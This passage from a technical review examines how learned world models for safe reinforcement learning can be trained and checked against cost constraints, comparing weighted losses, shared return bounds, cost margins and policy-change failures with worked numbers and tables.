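2. replaces that pedestrian's path with one sampled from the model, and computes the output again;
3. repeats this for ten samples, and uses the largest change in output as the weight on that pedestrian's log-likelihood.

If a pedestrian steps into the road and the model predicts that they will stay on the pavement, replacing their actual movement with the prediction changes the car's braking, so the error gets a large weight. An error about someone walking behind the car gets almost no weight. The controller doesn't have to be differentiable, so the method suits real driving software with many hand-written rules.

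The team tested the models in the CARLA driving simulator, on a 200 m road where pedestrians sometimes crossed. Crossings were more common in the tests than in training. The table shows results for six of the models, with 100 episodes each.

| Training objective | Collisions | Average position error | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 11 | 2.09 m | 10.0 m/s |
| Error in the control output only | 14 | 3.48 m | 10.5 m/s |
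| Likelihood, weighted by the controller's slope | 4 | 1.98 m | 9.5 m/s |
| Likelihood, weighted by one replacement | 7 | 2.29 m | 8.9 m/s |
| Likelihood, weighted by the largest of ten | 1 | 2.14 m | 9.5 m/s |
| True pedestrian distribution | 2 | 1.58 m | 10.5 m/s |

The drop from 11 collisions to 1 is unlikely to be chance. Position error rose slightly, so this is direct evidence that weighting can reduce harm even as ordinary accuracy gets a little worse. The difference between 1 and 4 collisions is too small to show that replacement works better than slopes, but McAllister and colleagues warn that a local slope can be a poor guide if it is noisy or changes sharply over the range of possible predictions. Training on control error alone, without the likelihood, produced the most collisions in the table.

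Part of the gain may come from the car driving more cautiously. It drove about 5% more slowly than with plain likelihood training. The weights depend on what the pedestrian actually did, so a model trained with them may overestimate how often people cross. The experiment covered only one type of road and one simple controller.

### ReCORS

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, weight the model's loss by a formula taken directly from the safety constraints. Their algorithm, ReCORS, requires hᵢ(s) ≤ 0 for every constraint i at every step, which is stricter than a budget on average cost. Each constraint has the form hᵢ(s) = h̄ᵢ(s) + bᵢ, where bᵢ is a constant, and the weight on state dimension j is

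wⱼ = Πᵢ ( |∂h̄ᵢ/∂sⱼ| / |bᵢ| + 1 ).

A dimension that appears in no constraint has a weight of 1. In their cartpole task, the pole must stay within 0.2 radians of upright and the cart within 2.4 m of the centre. If each limit counts as two constraints, one for each side, the weight is (1/0.2 + 1)² = 36 for the angle, about 2 for the cart's position and 1 for each of the two speeds.

Because h measures how far a state is from its limit, the weights don't vanish as they would with a yes-or-no cost. But for linear constraints they are the same in every state, so they make the model more accurate about the pole's angle in general, not specifically when the pole is about to pass its limit. They also don't reflect how an error affects later states. The pole's speed has the lowest weight, even though an error of 1 radian per second in the speed becomes an error of 0.05 radians in the angle one time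 step later, a quarter of the allowed range on either side. In the gridworld of Wang and colleagues, extra weight on the relevant dimensions made planning much worse, while extra weight on key events did not.

Ma and colleagues call their formula a heuristic. They accept that it may increase the unweighted prediction error, and so lower the reward, in exchange for better verified safety.

The weighted model is one part of a larger system, which checks a policy as follows:

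1. Run the policy 1,000 times, compare the results with the model's predictions, and use the errors to set a margin for each time step. The margins should contain the whole run 90% of the time. Statisticians call this method conformal prediction.
2. Predict the path from each of 2,000 new starting states, and check whether any state within the margins is unsafe. This is the reachability analysis.
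3. Turn the share of starting states that pass into a lower bound on the probability of a safe run.

The weights suit this procedure because, if each constraint limits a single dimension, only the margins in those dimensions matter. Narrowing those margins, even if the others widen, lets the system verify safety for longer.

With the published settings, the bound is (share passing − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95, so the guaranteed safety probability is only 83% even for a policy that passes every check. The proof also requires the margins to hold 90% of the time from every starting state, but standard conformal prediction ensures this only on average over starting states. Correcting for this would lower the bound by less than one percentage point for a policy that passes every check.

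Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five safe-learning algorithms, using ten seeds, in seven environments: cartpole, lane following, drones in two and three dimensions, a car reaching goals, HalfCheetah, and the two-dimensional drone with a nonlinear distance constraint. In cartpole, ReCORS had a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while none of the others had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second. Two of the others matched its guarantees in some drone tasks, but only because their drones hardly moved. In several environments, other algorithms earned more reward but were much less safe. ReCORS also had very few actual safety violations over much longer runs.

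In an ablation on the three-dimensional drone and the goal-reaching car, replacing the weights with equal ones lowered verified safety, and the weighted version still earned good reward. This supports weighting by dimension as part of a system that also measures the model's remaining error. But verified safety improves whenever the relevant margins get narrower, even if the policy behaves the same, so the ablation doesn't show that the weights prevented any violations.

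## Can model and policy share one objective that bounds real return and cost?

A weighted loss still gives the model and the policy different objectives. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains both on the same objective, a lower bound on the real expected return that holds however inaccurate the model is. A similar bound on cost follows from the same inequality, but it is hard to estimate where violations are rare. The usual alternative is to keep the likelihood-trained model and add a margin to its predicted cost.

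### One inequality for model and policy

Take a single action whose outcome x earns a positive reward R(x). Let p(x) be the outcome's real probability and q(x) its probability in the learned model. The real expected reward equals an average over the model's outcomes if each one has the weight p/q:

E_p[R] = E_q[ R × p/q ].

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

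log E_p[R] ≥ E_q[ log R + log(p/q) ].

If we know the ratio p/q, we can calculate the right-hand side from simulated outcomes alone. The average of log(p/q) is minus the KL divergence of the model from reality, so the bound falls as the model gets worse. Likelihood training averages the same kind of logarithm over real outcomes, so it heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to something that happens. The bound averages over the model's outcomes instead, so missing a rare event lowers it only slightly, but giving any probability to an impossible event makes it minus infinity.

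For a whole run, the policy's action probabilities are the same in the model and in reality, so they cancel. With discounting, Eysenbach and colleagues arrive at a new reward,

r̃ = (1 − γ) log r + log( p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′ | s, a) ) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ).

Its expected discounted sum in the model never exceeds the logarithm of the real expected return. The first term represents the task, the second penalises transitions that are more common in the model than in reality, and the third is a constant. A change to the model or the policy that raises this sum also raises the return that the bound guarantees.

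Rewards have to be positive because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and even small positive rewards make the bound loose. For example, one of the test environments gives a reward of 0.001 per step and 10 per step at the goal, with γ = 0.9. An agent that arrives after ten steps and stays there gets a return of about 35. Even with a perfect model and no randomness, the bound guarantees only 0.25. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and it raises the guarantee to 13 after subtracting the extra reward. Eysenbach and colleagues also derived a version of the bound that can become exact, but it may need a model whose predictions depend on the whole run so far, and they found no algorithm for it.

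### A classifier in place of the true probabilities

Nobody knows p, so the algorithm, called MnM, estimates the ratio with a classifier. The classifier sees real and simulated transitions that start from the same state and action, and outputs the probability D that a transition is real. If it is as accurate as possible, D/(1 − D) equals p/q. Training repeats these steps:

1. Simulate transitions with the model, and add log(D/(1 − D)) to the logarithm of each reward.
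2. Improve the policy on this new reward.
3. Update the model so that its next states have high value and the classifier mistakes them for real ones.
4. Update the classifier, and occasionally collect new real data.

The value term in step 3 makes the model optimistic. In a random environment, the ideal model multiplies the true probability of each run by its return and then rescales, so high-return runs are more likely in the model than in reality. This model still gives a valid lower bound with the new reward, but it overestimates the return with the original reward.

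### Experiments with the shared objective

On a small grid, Eysenbach and colleagues confirmed that the bound always stayed below the real return. In a 10 × 10 maze where half of the agent's moves are random, MnM learned faster than an ordinary algorithm that used the correct model. The optimistic model turned the random moves toward the goal, which made the goal easier to find. In this test, however, they calculated the ideal model from the true dynamics instead of learning it.

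An experiment on a 15 × 15 grid with obstacles is closer to a safety problem. The model had to use the same dynamics throughout each 3 × 3 block of cells, so it could not represent the obstacles correctly. Without the classifier term, the agent tried to walk through a wall and never reached the goal. With the term, it avoided the cells near obstacles and reached the goal. The classifier also had limited capacity, and it too was derived from the true dynamics. The team had to smooth the classifier's output because the model allowed impossible moves, which would otherwise carry an infinite penalty.

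In the simulated robot experiments, the classifier term, which discourages the policy from exploring where the model is wrong, hurt performance. The team therefore used MnM-approx, which keeps the new model loss but trains the policy on the original reward. MnM-approx did about as well as MBPO with its usual likelihood model on three walking and running tasks. It beat MBPO on all four robotic claw tasks (p ≤ 0.03) and a model-free algorithm on two of them. It also beat a value-aware loss and a value-weighted likelihood on the one claw task where the team compared them.

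These results support the model loss, but MnM-approx has no bound on return because it combines an optimistic model with the original reward. In the half-cheetah task, the learned model overestimated how likely the cheetah was to stay upright after tripping. If a constraint limited the cost of falling, a policy trained on this model's predicted cost would take too many risks.

### Later ways of training the model for return

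*Simplifying Model-based RL* (Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2022) extended the bound to latent world models. Its method, Aligned Latent Models (ALM), trains the encoder, the model and the policy on one objective. The objective is the total reward over a few simulated steps, plus a learned value for what follows, minus a penalty when the predicted latent differs from the encoding of the real next observation. After 200,000 steps of experience, ALM led on four of five simulated robot tasks. On a simplified humanoid, its return was 5,306, compared with 1,470 for the best competitor.

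The shared objective may not have caused the improvement, since the closest competitor also had a different architecture. Removing the value term from the encoder's training made little difference, but removing the consistency penalty badly hurt performance. Ghugare and colleagues also dropped the logarithm of the reward and gave the policy's classifier term a weight of 0.1, and they note that the resulting objective is not guaranteed to be a bound. The consistency penalty could also reduce safety, because it encourages the encoder to drop features that are hard to predict, such as a hazard that appears suddenly.

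Nikishin and colleagues had already tried a more direct approach in 2021. They adjust the model's parameters θ by following their effect on the planner's action values, then on the policy, and finally on the real return. Differentiating through every planning step would be expensive, so they use the implicit function theorem. If the finished planner has parameters w that satisfy f(θ, w) = 0, then

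dw/dθ = −(∂f/∂w)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ.

The formula needs only the finished solution, regardless of how the planner found it. For neural networks, the team replaced the inverse matrix with the identity and minimised the Bellman error on real transitions instead of maximising return directly.

In cartpole, one of these models with a single hidden unit led to the maximum return of 500, even though it predicted unrealistic cart positions and an almost constant cart velocity. The models trained this way had a higher squared error than a randomly initialised network. A planner could not use such a model to keep the cart within a position limit.

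Nikishin and colleagues also proved that the error in the optimal values is at most ε/(1 − γ), while the corresponding bound for a likelihood model contains 1/(1 − γ)². This comparison is less favourable than it looks because ε, the model's error in the Bellman update, can itself grow with 1/(1 − γ) for a given error in the transition probabilities.

More recent methods also aim to increase return. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) adds a bias toward high reward to the likelihood objective. For small finite problems, it provably converges to an optimal policy if the bias shrinks at a suitable rate. *DRILL* (2026) trains a robot's world model to maximise the return the policy achieves after the policy's next update. Across five simulators, this raised success rates despite higher pixel error.

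*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead trains the model adversarially, searching a permitted set of models for the one that gives the policy the lowest return. This pessimism is closer to what a safety constraint needs, since a model trained toward the same objective as the policy can make a dangerous plan look good.

### Turning the bound around for cost

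Eysenbach and colleagues did not consider constraints, so the cost bound below is a derivation from their inequality and has no experiment behind it. Putting cost in place of reward gives

E_p[C] ≥ exp( E_q[ log C + log(p/q) ] ).

This guarantees that the real cost is at least a certain amount, which is useless for staying within a budget. To get an upper bound, choose a number C_max larger than any possible cost and apply the inequality to C_max − C, which is always positive:

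E_p[C] ≤ C_max − exp( E_q[ log(C_max − C) + log(p/q) ] ).

Suppose an action really causes a violation 2% of the time, each violation costs 1, and C_max = 2. The true expected cost is 0.02. If the model is correct, the ratio p/q is 1 everywhere and the bound is

2 − exp(0.98 log 2 + 0.02 log 1) = 0.0275.

Now suppose the model puts the probability of a violation at only 0.1%. Its predicted cost is 0.001, so a planner with a budget of 0.01 would accept the action. The bound is

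2 − exp(0.999 log 2 + 0.001 log(0.02/0.001) + 0.999 log(0.98/0.999)) = 0.0335,

and a planner that used it would reject the action. Even a model that ruled out violations completely would have a bound of 0.04.

The choice of C_max makes a large difference:

| C_max | Bound, correct model | Bound, model predicting 0.1% | Model probability that makes the bound exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.052 | 0.020 | 0.19% |
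| 2 | 0.0275 | 0.0335 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.16 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.020 | 1.6 | 1.98% |

A large C_max makes the bound nearly exact when the model is correct, but it magnifies any model error because the bound adds roughly C_max times the KL divergence. The last column shows that the best model for this bound always predicts too few violations, so its predicted cost is too low and only the corrected figure is safe to use.

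Long runs magnify the error further. With γ = 0.99, a cost of at most 1 per step and C_max = 2 per step, the bound for a model that predicts no cost at all is

200 × (1 − exp(−100 × KL)),

where KL is the average divergence per step in the states that the policy visits in the model. To certify a budget of 1, this divergence must be below about 0.00005, which corresponds to an error of 1% of the noise in a one-dimensional Gaussian's mean. The classic simulation lemma required an error a hundred times smaller.

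### Two weaknesses of the cost bound

The ratio p/q is hardest to estimate where violations are rare, and tiny errors in it matter. In the example with the 0.1% model, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of real and simulated outcomes would output 0.952 for a violation and 0.495 for a safe outcome. Suppose the trained classifier instead outputs 0.5 for everything. It is wrong by only half a percentage point on safe outcomes, which make up 99.9% of the simulated ones, but the calculated bound falls from 0.0335 to 0.0014, far below the true cost of 0.02. Learning the difference requires real violations, and 1,000 real transitions contain only about 20.

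The second weakness is that one model generally can't make the reward and cost bounds tight at the same time. If the violation is a shortcut that earns a reward of 4, while the safe outcome earns 1, the true expected reward is 1.06.

| Model | Violation probability | Lower bound on reward | Upper bound on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for reward | 7.5% | 1.06 | 0.188 |
| Correct | 2.0% | 1.03 | 0.0275 |
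| Best for cost | 1.0% | 1.01 | 0.020 |

The reward bound improves when the model exaggerates the profitable shortcut, but the cost bound is then more than nine times the true cost. Each bound holds for any model, so a designer could train one model for reward and another for cost. That would require a second classifier, and the cost classifier would still have few violations to learn from.

### Adding a margin to the predicted cost

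Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, leave the likelihood model alone and make the planner more cautious. Their method, CAP, replaces the cost in the model with

C(s, a) + γ β u(s, a),

where β limits the size of the cost value function and u(s, a) limits the model's error for that state and action. If both limits are correct, every policy that stays within budget under the inflated cost also stays within budget in reality.

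For a finite number of states |S| and actions |A|, data can provide the error limit. If the log contains n visits to a state-action pair, CAP's theory uses

u = √( |S| / (8n) × ln(4|S||A| / δ) ),

and the safety guarantee then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. A slightly larger u extends the guarantee to every policy used during training.

The margin is usually very large. For a grid with 64 cells and four actions, with γ = 0.99, a cost of at most 1 per step and δ = 5%, keeping the total margin below 1 would require nearly eight billion logged visits to each state-action pair on the policy's route. Ma, Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical margin can leave the planner with no acceptable policy.

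In practice CAP uses u = κ/√n and adjusts κ after each episode:

κ ← κ + α (J_C − d),

where α is a step size. An episode over budget makes the planner more cautious, and one under budget makes it less so. This gives up the guarantee, because κ keeps falling until the real cost approaches the limit.

In 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds, CAP came close to the best possible reward and never used a policy that exceeded the budget. The same planner without a margin eventually found the best policy but had the most violations before that. Ma, Bastani and colleagues present this as support for their theorems, although the experiment used the adjustable margin and the theorems cover the much larger one.

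They then tested neural models on a half-cheetah with a speed limit and on Car-Racing with image inputs. In Car-Racing, any skid breaks the limit. The table compares CAP with two model-free algorithms for constrained problems. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps.

| Task and cost limit | Method | Return | Final cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, 152 | CAP | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 of 100 |
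| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,437 | 151 | 108 of 1,000 |
| | FOCOPS | 1,591 | 160 | 203 of 1,000 |
| Car-Racing, 0 | CAP | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 of 200 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | −3.2 | 0.3 | 101 of 200 |
| | FOCOPS | 16.2 | 3.9 | 172 of 200 |

CAP needed only a tenth of the data on half-cheetah, and a much smaller share of its episodes went over the limit. On Car-Racing it still skidded in nearly half of its training episodes. The margin's effect is clearest when κ is fixed. With κ at 0 or 0.1, training costs and violations were high on both tasks, and with κ at 10 the agent hardly learned to earn reward.

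### Guarantees that start from a safe policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine a margin with a fallback. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy obtained from old data or a simulator. Before each step, SOOPER:

1. adds up the discounted cost of the run so far;
2. adds a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and following the cautious policy afterwards;
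3. takes the proposed action if the total is below the budget, and otherwise lets the cautious policy act.

The pessimistic estimate comes from the learned model, with a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty at each step. When training the new policy in simulation, SOOPER ends each run as soon as the cautious fallback policy would take over. The final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would earn from there, so the new policy learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely earn more.

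Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm SOOPER satisfies the limit on expected cost in every training episode. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics with known limits on their complexity, and uncertainty estimates that contain the true dynamics. The cautious policy must also be safe under every model that is plausible at the start. In simulated benchmarks and on real hardware, SOOPER did better than competing algorithms on both safety and reward.

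The penalty in the proof is again very strict. With four state variables, γ = 0.99 and all other constants except the noise level set to 1, the model's uncertainty would have to be below about 1/30,000 of the noise level to keep the total penalty below 1.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that such penalties often make an agent too conservative. Its algorithm samples a set of plausible models and requires the policy to meet the cost limit in every one, much as control engineers design a controller for a whole uncertainty set. The guarantee requires enough samples for at least one to be close to the true dynamics. B is the paper's limit on how far the true dynamics may be from the initial guess. With B = 2, 95% confidence requires at least 8,900 samples for a state with four variables and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for the 17 variables of half-cheetah,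 and another term in the full formula raises both numbers. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples are enough in practice, and they also tested the method on real robots.

### What has to be true for each approach

The two approaches fail in different ways. Suppose the model predicts a 0.1% chance of violation for the action whose actual chance is 2%, and a designer adds a standard 95% margin for a frequency measured in n independent trials, √(ln 20 / 2n).

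| Trials | Predicted cost plus margin | Covers the true cost of 0.02? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.040 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | No |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | No |

The margin is valid only if the model reproduces the frequency in the data. If limited capacity keeps the prediction at 0.1%, more data shrinks the margin but not the error. The margin therefore needs to be based on an estimate of the error from both model bias and limited data.

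The derived cost bound stays at 0.0335 regardless of the number of trials. It holds even if the model class doesn't contain the true dynamics, but it requires an accurate classifier and a model that assigns zero probability to impossible transitions. The second condition is difficult to meet with a neural model that makes Gaussian predictions, because a Gaussian assigns some probability to every state, including positions inside a wall.

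For now the margin is the more practical choice, because it works with existing models and has been tested on real robots, but its guarantees depend on the accuracy of the error estimate. ReCORS measures its errors on real runs instead, but someone has to carry out those runs before knowing whether the policy is safe.

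## What happens when the policy, the task or the constraint changes?

A decision-aware model leaves out whatever doesn't affect the current decision, so its training doesn't make it accurate about those things when the decision changes. In the corridor example, freezing the lamp was harmless until the lamp marked a hazard. A likelihood model uses capacity on details that no task needs, but its training doesn't depend on a reward or a cost. Yu and colleagues argue that a model is accurate only relative to a declared set of policies, value functions and outcomes, which they call a "decision contract". Changing the policy, task or constraint can take the planner outside that set.

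### A new policy

The purpose of planning is to find a better policy than the one that gathered the data, so the planner always needs values for policies that the model has not seen. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how well MuZero's model supplies them. They used three environments without randomness, so each sequence of actions has one true outcome. For a sequence of h actions, they compared the real discounted reward with the model's prediction:

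| Σ γᵏ r_{t+k} − Σ γᵏ r̂_{t+k} |, with both sums running from k = 0 to h − 1.

This measure leaves out MuZero's learned value function and so isolates the errors of the model.

| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Longest prediction for the agent's own policy | 10 steps | 10 steps | 5 steps |
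| Length of the ranked action sequences | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Free search with the learned model | Works partly | Fails | Fails |
| Search guided by the old policy | Beats the old policy | Beats the old policy | Does not beat it |

Even for the agent's own policy, the error was near zero only over short horizons and grew steadily as the horizon lengthened. He et al. then ranked every possible action sequence of a given length by how likely the agent was to choose it. Less likely sequences had larger errors in all three environments.

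A third test used saved copies of each agent from different points in training. Each model was most accurate about the policy saved at the same time. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies their agent learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

The last two rows of the table show the effect on planning. MuZero's search normally follows a policy prior, a network that learns to imitate the results of earlier searches. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, the search could try any action, and it failed completely in two environments. In Cart Pole, it did much worse than the same search with a perfect model. The prior helps partly by keeping the search among familiar actions. In Cart Pole, simulated paths that followed the prior had smaller value errors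 than unguided ones.

These search tests replaced the learned value function with random play at the end of each simulated path, so they understate what the complete MuZero agent can do. They also included no likelihood-trained model, which would probably also become less accurate away from its training data. He et al. suggest that models trained with other losses might generalise better when data are scarce, because those losses give the model more to learn from, but did not test this.

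For safe control, the result suggests that adding a constraint late can be risky. If an agent gathered its data without the constraint, it may have rarely taken the cautious actions that the constraint now requires, and the model would then be least accurate about those actions. A policy prior would not help, because it would steer the search back toward the old behaviour.

### A new task

A new reward function R′ gives every policy a new value function V′. As with cost, the model's new value updates are guaranteed to be correct only if V′ lies in the span of the functions the model matched.

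If a model matches a fixed policy's value functions V₁ and V₂ under two rewards R₁ and R₂, it also matches that policy's value function under any weighted sum aR₁ + bR₂, which is aV₁ + bV₂. But the planner will usually choose a different policy for the new reward, and the model may never have matched that policy's values.

Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, compared the two kinds of model after such a change. In their simplest test, an agent moves in two directions. A step actually covers 1.5 units in the first direction and 5 in the second, but the model must use one step length for both. The training reward depends only on the first direction. The new reward puts up to 20% of its weight on the second, where the reward rises with distance up to 13 units and then drops to −201.

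| Model | Step length | Predicted position after a step from 10 | True position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to maximise return | about 1.5 | 11.5 | 15 |
| Trained by likelihood | 3.25 | 13.25 | 15 |

At position 10, a planner using the first model takes another step and lands beyond the cliff. A planner using the likelihood model predicts that it would land just past 13, so it stops. This is partly luck, since both planners would go over if the cliff were at 14. But in the experiments, the likelihood model also tended to transfer better, while the return-trained model got much worse as the reward became less like the one used in training.

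A third model did best. Sharma and colleagues trained it to maximise the average return over a range of reward weights while keeping the return for the original weights above a floor. The designer only has to state the range in advance, but the method needs access to the true simulator during training and gives no assurance about rewards outside the range.

In their cancer simulator, the planner decides when to give a drug, and the reward trades tumour shrinkage against drug concentration. For patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, the range-trained model led to about 35% shrinkage, compared with 20% for the model trained on a single reward. Its returns were also higher than the likelihood model's. But its error in predicting drug concentration was 12 times the likelihood model's, and the single-reward model's error was 28 times the likelihood model's. If a doctor later set a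 firm limit on concentration, these two models would be worse than the likelihood model for checking whether a treatment stayed within it, even though they chose better treatments.

### What the latent state keeps

In a latent model, the encoder may have discarded information that the new task needs. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested this with four hidden quantities and a conspicuous distractor drawn into the same image. The model was trained to reconstruct the image, but the distractor dominated the reconstruction loss. Vakalis then added value targets and measured how much of the variation in the four quantities a linear readout could recover from the latent.

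The readout recovered 10% with one value target and 77% with a target that covered all four quantities. As the number of independent targets rose from one to four, the model stored one quantity per target. Giving a single target more weight did not make the model store more quantities, so a designer can't prepare a model for new tasks by training it harder on the current one.

The result depends on what the images show. In another environment, every image clearly showed all four quantities. There, a model trained on reconstruction alone stored all four, and a model with one value target earned at least 90% of the return of a model with the full set of targets.

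### Do multi-task agents overcome the problem?

The best counter-evidence comes from agents that learn many tasks with one model. In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) trained a single 317-million-parameter agent on 80 control tasks. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) describes that agent's successor, Newt, which learned 200 tasks. On 20 other tasks, Newt's average score was 0.192 before any further training, compared with 0.013 for an untrained agent. After 100,000 steps of practice on each new task, Newt averaged 0.868 and the agent that started untrained averaged 0.480.

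So a model that learns to predict rewards and values can carry a lot over to new tasks. But neither agent is purely value-equivalent. Like SPOWL, which builds on TD-MPC2, both include the squared error of the predicted next latent state in their loss, which trains the model to predict that state whatever the task. Training on two hundred tasks also involves many more value functions than training on one. The large gain came with new data from each task, and the comparison was with an agent trained from scratch, not with a likelihood-trained model.

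It is also unclear whether transfer depends on the world model itself. Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested MR.Q, an agent that trains its encoder with similar prediction losses but never plans with the model. On 28 unseen tasks, MR.Q scored 0.13 before further training and 0.62 after 200,000 steps, compared with 0.09 and 0.55 for Newt. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a good encoder. A good encoder helps an agent learn a new task quickly, but a planner that checks a constraint in simulation also needs accurate predictions.

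Results from camera images are weaker. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that a version of TD-MPC2 adapted to images succeeded in only 25.3% of attempts on a set of robot-arm tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still lists multi-task transfer as an open problem for TD-MPC2. These benchmarks measure reward or success, so they don't show whether a model's cost predictions transfer.

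### Three ways a constraint can change

Lowering the cost budget d leaves the cost function, and so each policy's expected cost, unchanged. But it restricts the planner to more cautious policies, which the model's training data may cover poorly. The model also has to be more accurate, because an error of 0.05 in expected cost is 5% of a budget of 1 but half of a budget of 0.1.

Choosing at random between policies with known rewards and costs can meet a tighter cost limit without new predictions from the model. Suppose one policy has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and another has a reward of 4 and a cost of 0. Tossing a coin to choose between them at the start of each run gives an expected reward of 7 and an expected cost of 0.5. A new policy might achieve a higher reward within the same limit, but the planner would have to rely on the model's predictions for it. The coin toss works only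 when the limit applies to average cost, since half the runs still have a cost of 1.

Changing λ changes the relative weights of reward and cost. Dividing R − λC by 1 + λ gives a weighted sum of reward and negative cost, with weights 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ). Sharma and colleagues studied this kind of change. Their cancer model was trained for reward weights between 0.5 and 1, which would correspond to values of λ between 0 and 1. A Lagrangian algorithm can raise λ far above 1 if the policy stays over budget.

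When λ, the weight on cost, changes, a model that matched reward and cost separately needs no refitting for a policy it already covers. If the model matched only the combined value at one λ, its errors in reward and cost may have cancelled there, and they no longer cancel at another λ. The log normally records reward and cost separately, so the designer can refit the model on old data. The designer needs new data when the new λ leads to a policy that visits states missing from the log.

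Suppose an operator closes off part of a floor that a robot used to cross, which adds a cost for entering that area. A value-equivalent model was not trained to keep the robot's position relative to the new boundary, so its latent state may not contain it. A likelihood model that predicts positions can apply the new cost to its predictions immediately, although its accuracy near the boundary depends on how often the robot went there.

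| Change | Refitting on old data is enough if | New data are necessary if |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter budget | The log covers the states that cautious policies visit | Those policies lead to unfamiliar states |
| Changed λ | The log has separate rewards and costs and covers the new policy | The new policy leads to unfamiliar states |
| New cost function | The log has raw observations from which to calculate the new cost, near the hazard too | The log lacks the hazard, or no sensor recorded it |

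Saving raw observations is therefore a simple precaution, because a log that contains only latents, rewards and old costs can't be used to recover what the encoder discarded.

Likelihood training does not guarantee that a model stores the information either. In a second experiment, Vakalis used a coefficient that a model can infer only from changes over time, much as a driver infers a road's grip from how the car moves. A simple regression on the raw inputs recovered 81% of the coefficient's variation. Yet none of five models trained to predict the next observation had stored it, because knowing it would have improved their loss by only about 0.3%.

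Refitting on the same data could recover the coefficient. Vakalis added an output that had to predict it, and in one training run the latent then captured 78% of the coefficient's variation. In a second run, the model only memorised the training episodes until Vakalis raised the weight on the new output tenfold. The designer of a constraint that depends on grip would have to know to add such an output.

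### Every imperfect model misranks some policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable, for a given reward and set of policies, if it ranks the worse of two policies in the set above the better one. This definition depends only on the order of the policies, not on the size of any error. The earlier result about policies that change over time left open whether a smaller set might be safe. For finite numbers of states and actions, the paper proves that exploitation is also unavoidable in any set that contains some policy and all sufficiently similar ones. As before, the only exceptions are models that rank every policy correctly and cases where all policies have the same value, either in the model or in reality.

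The proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. At each policy, it compares the direction of change that raises the true value fastest with the direction that raises the model's value fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, which gives a pair of policies that the model misranks. If they agree at every policy, the model must rank all policies correctly. The argument still applies when only policies with close to the best value are considered, or only nearly deterministic ones, because the same small changes are possible within those sets.

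*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that, even for a finite list of policies, there may be no imperfect transition model that never reverses their true order. Its counterexample has three policies. One earns 1 at every step, one earns nothing, and the third falls in between. Every possible transition model ranks them in the same order, so no model can be imperfect in the required sense of ranking them differently. The result is different for the related problem of reward hacking, where the reward is wrong instead of the model. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under mild conditions, any finite list of policies allows an imperfect reward that never reverses the true order.

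The general guarantee fails in this example, although no model misleads the planner. A designer with ten candidate controllers can still check the model's ranking of those ten. If the model's predicted value for each controller is within B of the true value, any two controllers whose predicted values differ by more than 2B are ranked correctly.

### How far ahead is planning safe?

Tiny reversals may not matter, so the paper also defines a relaxed version, in which the model and reality must disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε each. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of next-state probability that the model misplaces for any state and action. No such disagreement is possible if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

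H = [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2.

| Largest transition error δ | Safe horizon, ε = 0.1 | Safe horizon, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 10.6 | 33 |
| 0.01% | 32 | 101 |
| 0.0001% | 317 | 1,001 |

The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's tight simulation lemma and cannot be improved for this error measure. In their example, a 1% transition error cut the estimated value of a safe state from 100 to about 50. A model that does not distinguish a safe action from one carrying that 1% risk also assigns the risky action a value of 100, so the risky action is preferred.

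Likelihood training reduces an average loss, but δ is a worst case. A model can predict almost every logged transition well and still be badly wrong about one rare state and action. In that case δ is close to 1, and the safe horizon shrinks to about 1 + ε, little more than a single step.

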